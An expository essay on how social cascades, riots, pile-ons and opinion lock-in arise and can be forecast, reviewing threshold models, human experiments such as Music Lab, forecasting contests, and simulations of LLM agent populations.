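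Users who are connected mainly to like-minded people are less afraid of being called out, so they share more, but the articles they share are less likely to reach other groups. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the net effect is more sharing of sufficiently unreliable articles and less sharing of sufficiently reliable ones. A platform that wants as many shares as possible will therefore separate users into two isolated camps when an article is unreliable and connect everyone when it is reliable. The more polarised the users are, the more often the platform will isolate them.

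Forecasting is a problem in this model too, because more than one forecast can be self-fulfilling. Sharing becomes more worthwhile as others share more, so the same users can have one equilibrium with a lot of sharing and another with little. If everyone were like the first reader, it could be rational for all of them to share the article or for none of them to.

Greater intelligence would remove part of the problem, because superintelligent minds could often check whether an article is true, which the users in the model cannot do. They might also agree more after seeing the same evidence, though not necessarily about politics or values. But intelligence alone would not stop a member from valuing approval more than accuracy. That would require different rewards or different members.

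### Granovetter's crowd

The next kind of cascade doesn't require anyone to have a false belief. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studies decisions whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make them. One example is whether to join a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. He assumes that people are rational, so the threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs.

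He imagines 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, then the one with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, one person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends. The two crowds differ by one point in one person's threshold, but newspapers would probably describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

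This can happen even when thresholds are not so neatly spaced. Granovetter also took 100 thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and varied their spread. As the standard deviation increased towards 12.2, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100.

A forecaster who knew every threshold exactly could predict each of these riots with simple arithmetic. The forecaster would start with the share of people already rioting, find the share whose thresholds are no higher than that number, and repeat the step with the new share until it stopped changing. Measuring the thresholds is harder. An error of one point in a single threshold can change the forecast from 100 rioters to one, and thresholds may shift with people's moods or the latest news.

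A crowd's make-up also depends on chance. If random crowds of 100 gather in a city where all thresholds from 0% to 99% are equally common, about half the crowds produce one rioter or none. A forecaster who knew only the city's thresholds could predict that proportion but not whether tonight's crowd would riot. Friendships also affect the outcome. When the people in Granovetter's simulations gave more weight to their friends' behaviour than to strangers', the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99 most often produced a single rioter.

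### Why some randomness helps

In Granovetter's model, rioters always act exactly at their thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaces this rule with a response function, which gives the probability that a member acts, given what it sees others do. In the paper's main simulations, a member whose threshold is 10 percentage points above the current level of participation has about a 12% chance of joining, and one whose threshold is 10 points below it has the same chance of staying out. Members who have joined can also drop out.

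Some randomness in how people act on their thresholds can make riots easier to predict. One test used random groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, where the average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation is 12.2. With exact thresholds, nearly everyone ended up taking part in about a quarter of the groups, and the riot failed in the rest. With some randomness, every group approached full participation within about 25 rounds, because a few people who acted early by chance were enough to bridge the gaps between thresholds. Groups of 1,000 got there within 10 rounds, but groups of 10 remained hard to predict.

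But randomness made outcomes harder to predict in groups whose members were less willing to join. With exact thresholds, these groups reliably did nothing because too few people were willing to start. Once randomness was added, cascades began in some of them after a few members happened to act together, and it was hard to tell which groups these would be. So whether randomness helps a forecaster depends on how close the group already is to acting.

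This matters for superintelligent minds because they might be more consistent than people. If members of a society always acted exactly at their thresholds, its collective behavior could depend on tiny differences between those thresholds, as it does in Granovetter's crowds. The simulations suggest that a large society of slightly erratic members would sometimes be easier to forecast, but they used a simple rule that does not represent minds able to anticipate one another's moves.

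### Preferences that people hide

A society can also be close to a cascade without anyone knowing it. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone strongly wants to act and needs to see only one other person act first. They all wait, so nobody acts. Granovetter's crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 is much less willing on average, but everyone in it riots.

The economist Timur Kuran used a related idea to explain why the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised so many people. He argued that people who oppose a government often pretend to support it because they fear the consequences of dissent. He calls this preference falsification. Opponents mostly see one another pretending to support the government, so they underestimate how many others agree with them, and a revolution can surprise even the people who carry it out.

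Suppose the second of Granovetter's crowds is a population living under an unpopular government. One person protests openly, and nobody joins because nobody has a threshold of 1. Then a price rise makes one person slightly angrier, lowering their threshold from 2 to 1. Nobody else can see this change, and that person has no reason to think it important, but the next protest will bring out everyone. Afterwards the government's fall may look inevitable, because people who hid their opposition can now admit it.

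Superintelligent minds might be better than people at both detecting pretence and pretending. If members could inspect one another's preferences, hidden opposition and the surprises it causes would largely disappear. If inspection were impossible or dissent remained dangerous, members would have no obvious reason to be more open just because they were more intelligent. An anonymous poll could count the hidden opponents, but publishing the result might start the revolution.

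### The arithmetic of pile-ons

A pile-on can happen even when members agree completely about the facts and the right outcome. Suppose 10,000 members see the same offensive message, and all of them think 100 rebukes would be fair. If they respond simultaneously, each sees that nobody has rebuked the sender yet and adds a rebuke. The sender receives 10,000 rebukes, 100 times as many as anyone wanted, even though each one seems reasonable on its own.

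As with the crowded bar, they could avoid this by each deciding at random, with a probability of 1/100, whether to rebuke the sender. The expected number of rebukes is then 100, and the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10. The sender would receive between 80 and 120 rebukes about 95% of the time.

To choose the right probability, members must know how many others have seen the message, how many rebukes those others think are fair, and how many will follow the same rule. If everyone believes the audience is 10,000 but it is really 50,000, the sender gets about 500 rebukes instead of 100. If the audience really is 10,000 but 1% of them ignore the rule and always send a rebuke, the total nearly doubles, from 100 to 199. Superintelligent minds might estimate these numbers well, but the size of the audience is hard to know when a message spreads unpredictably.

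Members would still need all this even if they could see a running count of rebukes and stop when it reached 100, because the count takes time to reach them. If members send 1,000 rebukes a second and each sees the count as it was one second earlier, they will have sent about 1,100 before anyone sees the count reach 100. Faster minds could make this worse. If members respond ten times as fast and the delay stays the same, the total rises to about 10,000, as if they had all acted at once.

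Disagreement about fairness also causes pile-ons, even if members take turns and see an exact count of rebukes. Suppose the totals they consider fair are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, and each member adds a rebuke if the count is below its own total. The milder members soon stop, but the harsher ones continue until the count approaches 1,000, twice what the average member thinks is fair.

Members who know everything they need may still have no incentive to hold back. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the reward for calling out a false article does not depend on how many others do so. The model does not cover pile-ons, but if rebukes bring the same kind of reward, a member assigned by random draw to stay silent can gain by rebuking anyway. If 100 others have already rebuked the target, one more makes the total only 1% larger, and the target bears nearly all of the harm. Members may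 also fear that others will take their silence for approval, so even a member who thinks the target has suffered enough may add another rebuke, unless they can prove that the draw assigned them to stay silent.

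## Tests on people: repeated social worlds and forecasting contests

If the cascade models are right, a society could turn out quite differently if a few early members happened to make other choices. A single fad or riot cannot confirm this, because we see only one outcome. Testing it takes an experiment that starts the same society several times.

### Eight histories of one music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with a website called Music Lab. Over two experiments, 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each experiment, an independent group of about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads served as the measure of each song's quality. The software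 put everyone else at random into one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets nearly all of them. To measure unpredictability, they took the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds, then averaged over the songs. If a song has 5% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, that pair contributes three percentage points. Two groups of 700 people would differ a little even without any influence, so they also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

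In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. In over 99% of comparisons in the first experiment and over 99.9% in the second, two randomly chosen worlds also differed from each other more than two halves of the independent group did. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

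The first experiment scattered the songs over a grid. The second listed them in order of popularity, and both inequality and unpredictability rose. The rise may not be due to social influence alone, because the sorted list made popularity more obvious but also put popular songs where people look first. The audience also went from 36% to 74% female, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

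### Party positions and the first ten people

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked whether similar accidents could decide which political party takes which side of an issue. They chose 20 statements on subjects where neither party had much of a position yet, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies, and asked 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans in two experiments whether they agreed. Each experiment had ten worlds. Participants in eight of them could see which party had been more likely to agree so far, but not by how much, while those in the other two answered without this information.

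In the first experiment, a survey of 2,271 people, influence made the parties disagree more. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement rose from 10 percentage points to 29. But on 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to agree in some worlds and less likely in others. For example, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character in one world while most Republicans opposed it, and the reverse was true in four other worlds. Using one world's results to guess which party would agree more with a statement in another world was no more accurate than tossing a coin.

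The gap between the parties among the first ten people to respond predicted the gap among later respondents well, with a correlation of 0.67. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted it less well. The paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another, both below 0.67. One figure may be the square of the other, since 0.43 squared is about 0.18.

In the second experiment, 2,310 participants competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. They also had to choose an explanation for their party's position before giving their own opinion. Macy and colleagues expected this design to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it, and 38% of the predictions went against the trend up to that point. This time, the outcome correlated more strongly with the worlds without influence (0.69) than with the first ten people's responses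 (0.42).

The researchers think people followed the crowd less because the extra tasks drew their attention to the statement itself and away from what others had said. The same may not be true of a society of habitual forecasters. The prize in the experiment depended on a separate survey, so participants could not win by guessing what the other players would do. Traders can profit from guessing what other traders will do, which gives them much more reason to watch one another.

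### False leads that disappear

Some social influence corrects itself. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) argues that a worse option (one that fewer people choose when they cannot see others' choices) can keep an accidental lead only if at least as large a share of the next people choose it after seeing that lead. Suppose 95% of the first group choose the worse option, but only 55% of an equally large second group do. Its overall share falls to 75%, so an even smaller share of the next group choose it, and so on until the better option is ahead.

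To test whether Music Lab's rankings corrected themselves over time, he split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song rankings in each half with the independent group's ranking. In the first experiment, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 in the earlier half and from 0.73 to 0.81 in the later half. Samples of the same size from the independent group itself reached only 0.79 in the later half, so the correction was nearly complete. In the second experiment, the correlation rose in seven of the eight worlds. He does not dispute that the songs' market shares varied between worlds, but he does dispute that their order would have kept varying in a longer experiment.

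*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), another experiment by Music Lab's creators, tested false leads directly. It reversed the popularity figures in a market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Yet van de Rijt analyzed the same data and found that the better song in each reversed pair was always catching up. Among the later half of participants, even the best song, which the reversal had put at the bottom of the list, had more downloads than the worst song in both worlds (75 to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other).

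He then ran his own experiment, in which 5,068 people made seven choices, each between two things such as wallpapers, songs or fictional election candidates. He gave the worse option in each pair a false lead of about 93% to 7%. The first 100 people chose it about half the time, but by the end the better option was ahead in all seven cases. Overall, between 34% and 43% of participants chose the worse option, slightly more than the 31% to 41% who did so without seeing any figures.

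Whether superintelligent minds would also resist a false lead depends on why people did. In an experiment by Goeree and colleagues that van de Rijt also reanalysed, people had to guess which of two urns a coloured ball came from after seeing everyone's earlier guesses. When 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, about 77% of people guessed wrong, and when 64% were wrong, about 57% did. People gave others' guesses less weight than perfect reasoners would have. This helped the group recover, as overconfidence does in the cascade models, but perfectly calibrated minds would not have that help.

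Self-correction also requires people to know about the better option. In another version of van de Rijt's experiment, each participant saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, and if both had picked the same option, the software recorded it as the participant's choice too. The worse option then won in two of the seven cases. Rumours resemble this version more than they resemble Music Lab, because someone who has heard only the rumour cannot pass on the correction.

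### A jump at the halfway mark

Macy and colleagues found no sign that their worlds were converging, and they think their display explains the difference from Music Lab. In Music Lab, each download of an unpopular song slightly weakened the signal the next person saw. In the party experiment, a person who went against the trend usually didn't change the display, because the same party was still ahead.

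Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, turned this into a general rule. They estimate an influence curve, the average group member's response function, which gives the probability that the next person chooses an option as a function of the share who have chosen it so far. The curve often jumps when an option's share passes one half. If the jump is larger than the difference in appeal between the two options when they are equally popular, the worse option can keep a lead indefinitely, which is known as lock-in.

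Suppose 42% of people choose option A and 58% choose option B when the two are equally popular, a difference in appeal of 16 percentage points. If A's share of new choices jumps by 20 points as A passes the halfway mark, with half of that jump above 42%, A gets 52% of new choices once it is just ahead, which is enough to keep its majority. If the jump is only 10 points, A gets 47% and loses its lead.

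The researchers tested the approach on data from van de Rijt, from Macy and colleagues, and from a third experiment, in which groups answered trivia questions. They first asked whether the whole influence curve allowed lock-in, and then whether lock-in had happened in at least one world.

| Experiment | Questions | Lock-in possible according to the curve | Lock-in then found | Lock-in found although the curve ruled it out |
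|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven choices with a false lead | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Party positions | 20 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Trivia questions | 30 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The simpler rule about the jump did about as well. Lock-in occurred in 27 of the 28 cases where the jump was larger than the difference in appeal, and in 5 of the 29 where it was not. Gelastopoulos and colleagues used the same choices to estimate the curves and to check the outcomes, but they report similar results when they used different choices for each.

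This may be the most useful result here for a society that wants to foresee its own cascades, because it shows that a forecaster can sometimes learn from individual reactions whether a group is prone to lock-in. That is a type forecast, and it doesn't identify which worlds will lock in. The result also suggests a remedy, since whoever designs the display decides whether members see exact numbers or only the leader's name.

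### Thinking ahead of one another

The participants in these experiments mostly reacted to what others had already done. More sophisticated people also think about what others are about to do, and some economists have argued that this should help a group settle into equilibrium sooner.

Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, tested this with the Mod Game. They analysed 22 groups of two to ten students, 123 in all. In each of 200 rounds, every player chose a number from 1 to 24 and got one point for each other player whose number was exactly one lower. The numbers formed a circle, so 1 beat 24. Some groups played in the opposite direction. As in rock-paper-scissors, every number loses to another, and the only equilibrium for groups of these sizes is for everyone to choose at random.

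The students' choices clustered together and moved round the circle by an average of 4.7 numbers per round, completing a lap in about five rounds. They earned more points this way than they would have by choosing at random. Frey and Goldstone estimate that players reasoned roughly two steps ahead of one another and learned to reason about half a step further over a session. This reasoning did not stop the cycles and seems to have driven them.

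This behaviour is easier for an outside forecaster to predict than equilibrium play. If everyone chose at random, nobody could have more than a one in 24 chance of guessing the next number, but a group that moves round a circle at a fairly steady speed is partly predictable. The students could presumably have noticed the same pattern, and exploiting it may have helped keep the group moving.

The experiment is weak evidence about minds that can reason hundreds of steps ahead. It shows that some extra sophistication need not make a group's behaviour more stable, but the game rewards players for being exactly one step ahead, which many situations do not. Very similar minds would also face the crowded-bar problem, because unless they randomised they would all choose the same number and score nothing. The group scores the most points when about half its members choose one number and the rest choose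 the next number up.

### One rebuke among ten

Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin tested something closer to a pile-on in *The Paradox of Viral Outrage* (2018). Over six studies, they showed 3,377 people racist, sexist or unpatriotic posts with angry replies, and asked their opinion of one person who had replied. In a typical comparison, some people saw two angry replies and others saw ten, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How viral outrage can backfire*.

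People judged the same reply more harshly when more people had also replied. They felt more sympathy for the author of the offensive post, even one described as a white supremacist, and this made the reply look more like bullying. In *Bad Mobs of Good People*, Neuroskeptic puts the difference at about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and notes that people judged even the first person to reply more harshly, though that person could not have known others would join in. In *When moral outrage goes viral, it can come across as bullying* (2018), a Stanford press release, Sawaoka describes this as a moral dilemma in which individually praiseworthy actions can add up to an unjust result.

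The extra sympathy did not appear when people had to write their own angry reply. Participants in a pile-on may therefore be less likely than bystanders to notice that it has gone too far. This difference seems to come more from their position than from their intelligence, and a more intelligent participant may not escape it. Superintelligent minds might at least know about the problem and ask a bystander whether the pile-on has gone too far.

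The Psychologist describes a follow-up of seven studies with 3,406 people. More outrage made condemning the offender seem more normal but also more excessive, and it won the offender more sympathy. Sawaoka suggests in *Can online viral outrage change hearts and minds* that collective outrage may therefore become less persuasive.

In these studies, people judged a pile-on that the researchers had made up, and nobody had to predict how large one would become. The studies support the claim that a total can seem unfair even when each part seems fine, but they do not show that the people involved failed to anticipate the total.

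### Social scientists against simple models

Forecasting contests test foresight more directly. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked teams of social scientists to predict, month by month for a year, changes in American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial and gender bias, and the mood of social-media posts. Every team received past data. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams made 546 forecasts in a second tournament, where returning teams could update their earlier predictions.

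On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public, or than simple statistical methods such as predicting that a quantity will stay at its historical average or continue in a straight line. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

This result is discouraging for type forecasts, which seemed safer in most of the theory. The teams had to forecast averages over a large population, not single events such as which post would go viral. But the tournaments began in 2020, during the pandemic, when past trends may have been an unusually poor guide. Knowing why people are prejudiced is also different from knowing how much the average level of prejudice will change in a year. It may hardly change, and then a forecast of "no change" is very hard to beat.

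### AI systems as forecasters

Contests between people and AI systems usually report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have memorised them. In the October 2025 results, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments) scored 0.081 after an adjustment for question difficulty, where lower is better. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and the much older GPT-4 scored 0.131. The models had already overtaken the general public. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and expected the best models to match superforecasters in about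 November 2026, with a wide margin of error. These scores are now a year old and far more capable models have come out since, so the gap may already be smaller or gone.

AI systems also compete in tournaments open to everyone. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 cup on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most of the people who entered.

Most of these questions are about topics such as elections, prices and conflicts, and few concern the kind of cascade that starts with a joke on a train. A more relevant test is whether a model can predict how people will react in an experiment. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects on more than 100,000 people,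 and had it simulate the participants' answers. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that could not have been in the model's training data because they were still unpublished when that data ended.

That is impressive for a model that is now old, but people in a survey experiment answer alone, so the model was predicting only individual reactions. A cascade also depends on how those reactions affect one another. Correlation doesn't measure errors of scale, either. If a model predicts every effect to be twice its real size, its correlation is still perfect, but a group it predicts will lock in might actually correct itself.

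The two lines of research complement each other, though. Gelastopoulos and colleagues needed an influence curve to tell which questions were prone to lock-in, and they got it by running the experiment. If an AI system could predict the curve accurately enough, it could warn of lock-in before anyone had made a choice. It would still need to see the first few choices to predict much about which way the group would go.

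### Missing skill or missing facts

Salganik and colleagues conclude that markets with social influence have inherent limits on prediction, "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion about what a forecaster cannot know from the songs and the general population, which were the same in every world. Each world had different people in it, who arrived in a different order. A forecaster who knew every visitor's taste and order of arrival would have had more information, and the experiment cannot show how much better that forecaster would have done.

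In the party experiment, the gap between the parties, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by an average of 0.28 between any two worlds. By a rough calculation, a forecaster who had to give one number per statement for all eight worlds would have had an average error of at least half that, or 0.14, however skilled the forecaster was. Watching the first ten of the more than 200 people in each world would have made much better forecasts possible, so part of the apparent unpredictability came from information that nobody had at the start. A superintelligent mind that knew those ten people well might have had some of that information in advance. But it would also have needed to know which ten would come first, and the software had assigned them to their worlds at random.

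Contests have the opposite weakness, because they show how well the best available forecasters do but not how well anyone could do. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 possible bank runs a 10% chance, and exactly 100 of them happen. The probabilities look perfectly accurate, and the Brier score is 0.09. That is the best possible score if chance really decided each case, but a forecaster who lacked a fact that would have identified all 100 banks could get the same score. If a better forecaster scores 0.04, some of the earlier error must have come from missing skill or information, but the remaining 0.04 could still be due to either chance or ignorance.

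In 2020 Salganik and other colleagues published the results of a contest in which 160 teams used the same detailed survey data to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. This suggests that cleverer methods would not have helped much with those data, but it gives little indication of what other data might have added.

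Researchers could learn more by combining the two designs. They could give forecasters everything they know about a group, ask them how often each outcome will occur, and then start the group many times. If the forecasts matched the frequencies, the remaining error in predicting a single run would come from whatever differed between the runs. The researchers could then hold more of those differences fixed and repeat the test. They would soon reach a limit with people, because nobody can hear the same rumour for the first time twice. With an AI agent, they could repeat the first hearing by restoring a copy saved before it.

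## Experiments on populations of AI agents

Saved copies also make an AI agent's reactions much easier to measure than a person's. Gelastopoulos and colleagues had to estimate people's reactions to a majority from the choices of whole groups, but researchers can ask a single AI agent the same question a few hundred times.

### Forecasting a cascade from single agents

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studies simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all copies of one language model with 7 billion parameters. A few randomly chosen agents started by sharing a political post, such as "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." Each of the others saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of the accounts it followed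 shared the post. The experiment used four posts and three kinds of network, with 100 cascades for each starting number of sharers.

Separately, they measured a single agent's response function. They told the agent that m of its k contacts had shared the post, asked 200 times whether it would share the post too, and counted the yes answers. They repeated this for every value of m at each of 147 values of k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

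Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the fraction of its contacts who had shared it, whereas most threshold models assume that people respond to only one of these. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one contact out of three had shared, an agent shared the gun-rights post 82% of the time and each of the other posts at most 23% of the time.

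To extend their results from one agent to a thousand, the researchers had to account for each agent having several chances to share. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.1 when one contact has shared, 0.2 when two have and 0.4 when three have. The probability that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43, so the probability that it has shared by the third exposure is 0.57. The researchers then put these probabilities into a standard theory of cascades, which works much like Granovetter's calculation for riots.

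The predictions closely matched the sizes of the actual cascades. They also matched the tipping points (the share of initial sharers needed for a post to reach at least half the network), although two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Simpler measurements gave much worse predictions. The researchers averaged the responses across the different numbers of contacts found in a network and assigned every agent that average. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, the average implied that almost any starting group would set off a huge cascade, whereas the full measurements put the tipping point between 4% and 13% of agents. In the sparsest network, the average erred in the opposite direction for the gun-rights post, failing to predict a cascade that reached most of the agents. The direction of the error depends on the post, so knowing the network alone is not enough to correct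 it.

The results also show roughly how much chance matters. The average cascade size had a median standard error of 0.001 over 100 runs, which implies that single runs typically had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Anyone who knew the starting share could therefore have made very good instance forecasts of size. But the largest standard error was 0.04, which implies a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. This occurred at a tipping point, where a forecaster could have given only the odds because some runs took off and others did not.

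### What made the forecasts possible

Baumann and Starnini call the close match "expected". Each agent based its decision only on the post, how many contacts it had and how many of them had shared the post, and the researchers had measured its response to these three factors. Their conclusions rest on one model, one prompt and four posts. The agents also had no memory, so their past experience never affected their decisions.

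If each agent remembered its last ten yes-or-no decisions, it could have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memories, and measuring every combination would take about two billion queries per post instead of two million. The researchers suggest adding such details one at a time until predictions match the simulated society. That might work for agents with simple memories, but a superintelligent mind would remember too much for anyone to test every case. A forecaster would have to know which few features of its memory affect its decision.

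The experimenters could also ask an agent the same question 200 times without the agent remembering, and nobody in the network read their forecasts. A member of a superintelligent society would have to persuade the others to answer millions of hypothetical questions, and those who guessed the purpose of the questions might not answer honestly. The society could partly avoid these problems by testing saved copies of its members, if the members agreed.

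Publishing the forecast would give the agents something new to react to. To account for this, the experimenters could include a forecast F in the prompt, remeasure the response for many values of F, and look for a fixed point. The method would still work in principle, but each value of F would require another full set of queries.

### Communities that argue

Most useful AI agents exchange reasons as well as yes-or-no decisions. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied over 10,000 communities of such agents in *Physics of Agents*, most with 32 members. The agents discussed either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement they could agree or disagree with. Each had its own persona and a mixture of friendly and unfriendly contacts. Over eight rounds, the agents sent their contacts short messages giving an opinion and one reason for it, and then reconsidered their opinions.

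The researchers predicted these discussions with a formula from the physics of magnets. The formula doesn't use the content of the messages. Each agent's score is a fixed leaning, which depends on its persona and the question, plus a contribution from each contact's current opinion, with friendly contacts counting for more. The score determines the probability that the agent will agree in the next round. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%.

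Given only the agents' initial opinions, the formula predicted their individual later opinions with 61% to 77% accuracy, depending on the model and the type of question. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, which gives changes of opinion as much weight as the more common cases in which an agent keeps its opinion. The formula was better at forecasting types of outcome across many communities. When the researchers used it to simulate them, it predicted the proportions that would keep their initial majority, reverse it, end in a split and so on, with an average error of about three percentage points for maths questions and five for political ones.

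Chance probably caused some of the error for individual cases. El and colleagues ran each community four times with the same personas, question and network, and the runs often ended differently. They differed only in the randomness with which language models choose their words. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the set-up could not have predicted how a given run would end without also predicting that randomness.

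More capable models were not clearly harder to predict. In groups of 64 agents, half running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the formula predicted later opinions with 70% accuracy on political questions and 67% on maths questions. Both figures are within the range for the four small models in the main experiment. But this was a single test with a different group size, and even these models are far from superintelligent.

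The formula also helps to explain where discussion led the groups. On maths questions, majorities that started out wrong switched to the correct answer more often than correct majorities switched to a wrong one, and agents with the correct answer had more influence on their friendly contacts. On political statements, groups running on three of the four small models tended to drift towards the political right. A member who assumed that discussion would only strengthen the initial majority would have been wrong in both cases. However, anyone could have learned these tendencies by watching enough earlier discussions.

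### A bias that shows only in company

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) seems to give a clearer case of a pattern that nobody could find in a single member. Populations of 24 agents played a naming game. Two agents at a time, chosen at random, each picked a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five turns but no information that it belonged to a population. The agents got no reward for agreement across the whole group, yet every population came to use a single letter. With three of the four language models, this took about 15 rounds.

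The letters were all equally good, but some won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference in their first choice. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M first 51% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. Populations of the same agents still favoured M.

The reason is how an agent responds to failure. An agent that has failed to match with M and then with Q goes back to M 85% of the time, but one that has failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q only 45% of the time. So a single agent does have the bias, but it appears only after two failures, not in the agent's first choice. This is weak emergence in Bedau's sense, but a fairly mild case, since someone who tested one agent with the right memories could predict the result without watching a population.

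In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words, for every possible state of an agent's memory. Simulations that used only these probabilities closely matched populations of the actual models. Interaction sometimes strengthened the preference that single agents started with, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. In the choice between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models started with nearly identical preferences, but populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his".

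Larger populations were easier to predict. For one model and one pair of words, the more successful word won in 63% of runs in the smallest populations shown, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. In most cases there was a size above which the same word always won, ranging from 2 agents to about 10,000. For two of the pairs, large populations of one model never settled on either word.

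Chance matters less in a large population here because each chance event affects only the two agents that meet. In Music Lab, by contrast, everyone in a world saw the same download counts, so an early chance event could influence all later visitors. A society whose members learn mostly from private conversations may therefore be easier to forecast than one with a public ranking, even if the members are the same.

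What a forecaster learns about one society may be of little use for another. Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents would have to insist on a different letter before the rest gave up an established one. The threshold ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Populations of one model abandoned the less favoured letter without any agent insisting on another. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, but none of these figures would be a safe guess for a society of superintelligent minds.

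Critics have argued that such results are "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning the models might be repeating what they read in training about similar experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that more work is needed and points to early results on group size. Leakage might explain why the agents converge at all, but it is harder to see how it would explain why M beats Q, or why different models favour different words.

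### Majorities and group size

Agents can also reach a convention by seeing what everyone else thinks and joining the majority. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), agents chose between two opinions with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose again.

For nearly all the models, an agent's probability of choosing the first opinion followed the formula P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)], where m is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. The "majority force", β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60% hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, so the majority hardly grows, but with β = 3, the agent chooses it about 77% of the time, and the majority grows quickly.

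Full agreement within a reasonable time requires β to be above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. In most of the models De Marzo and colleagues tested, β fell as groups became larger, so each of these models had a critical group size beyond which agreement became practically impossible: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The researchers compare these sizes with an estimate of about 200 for informal human groups, and report that the critical size grew exponentially with a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

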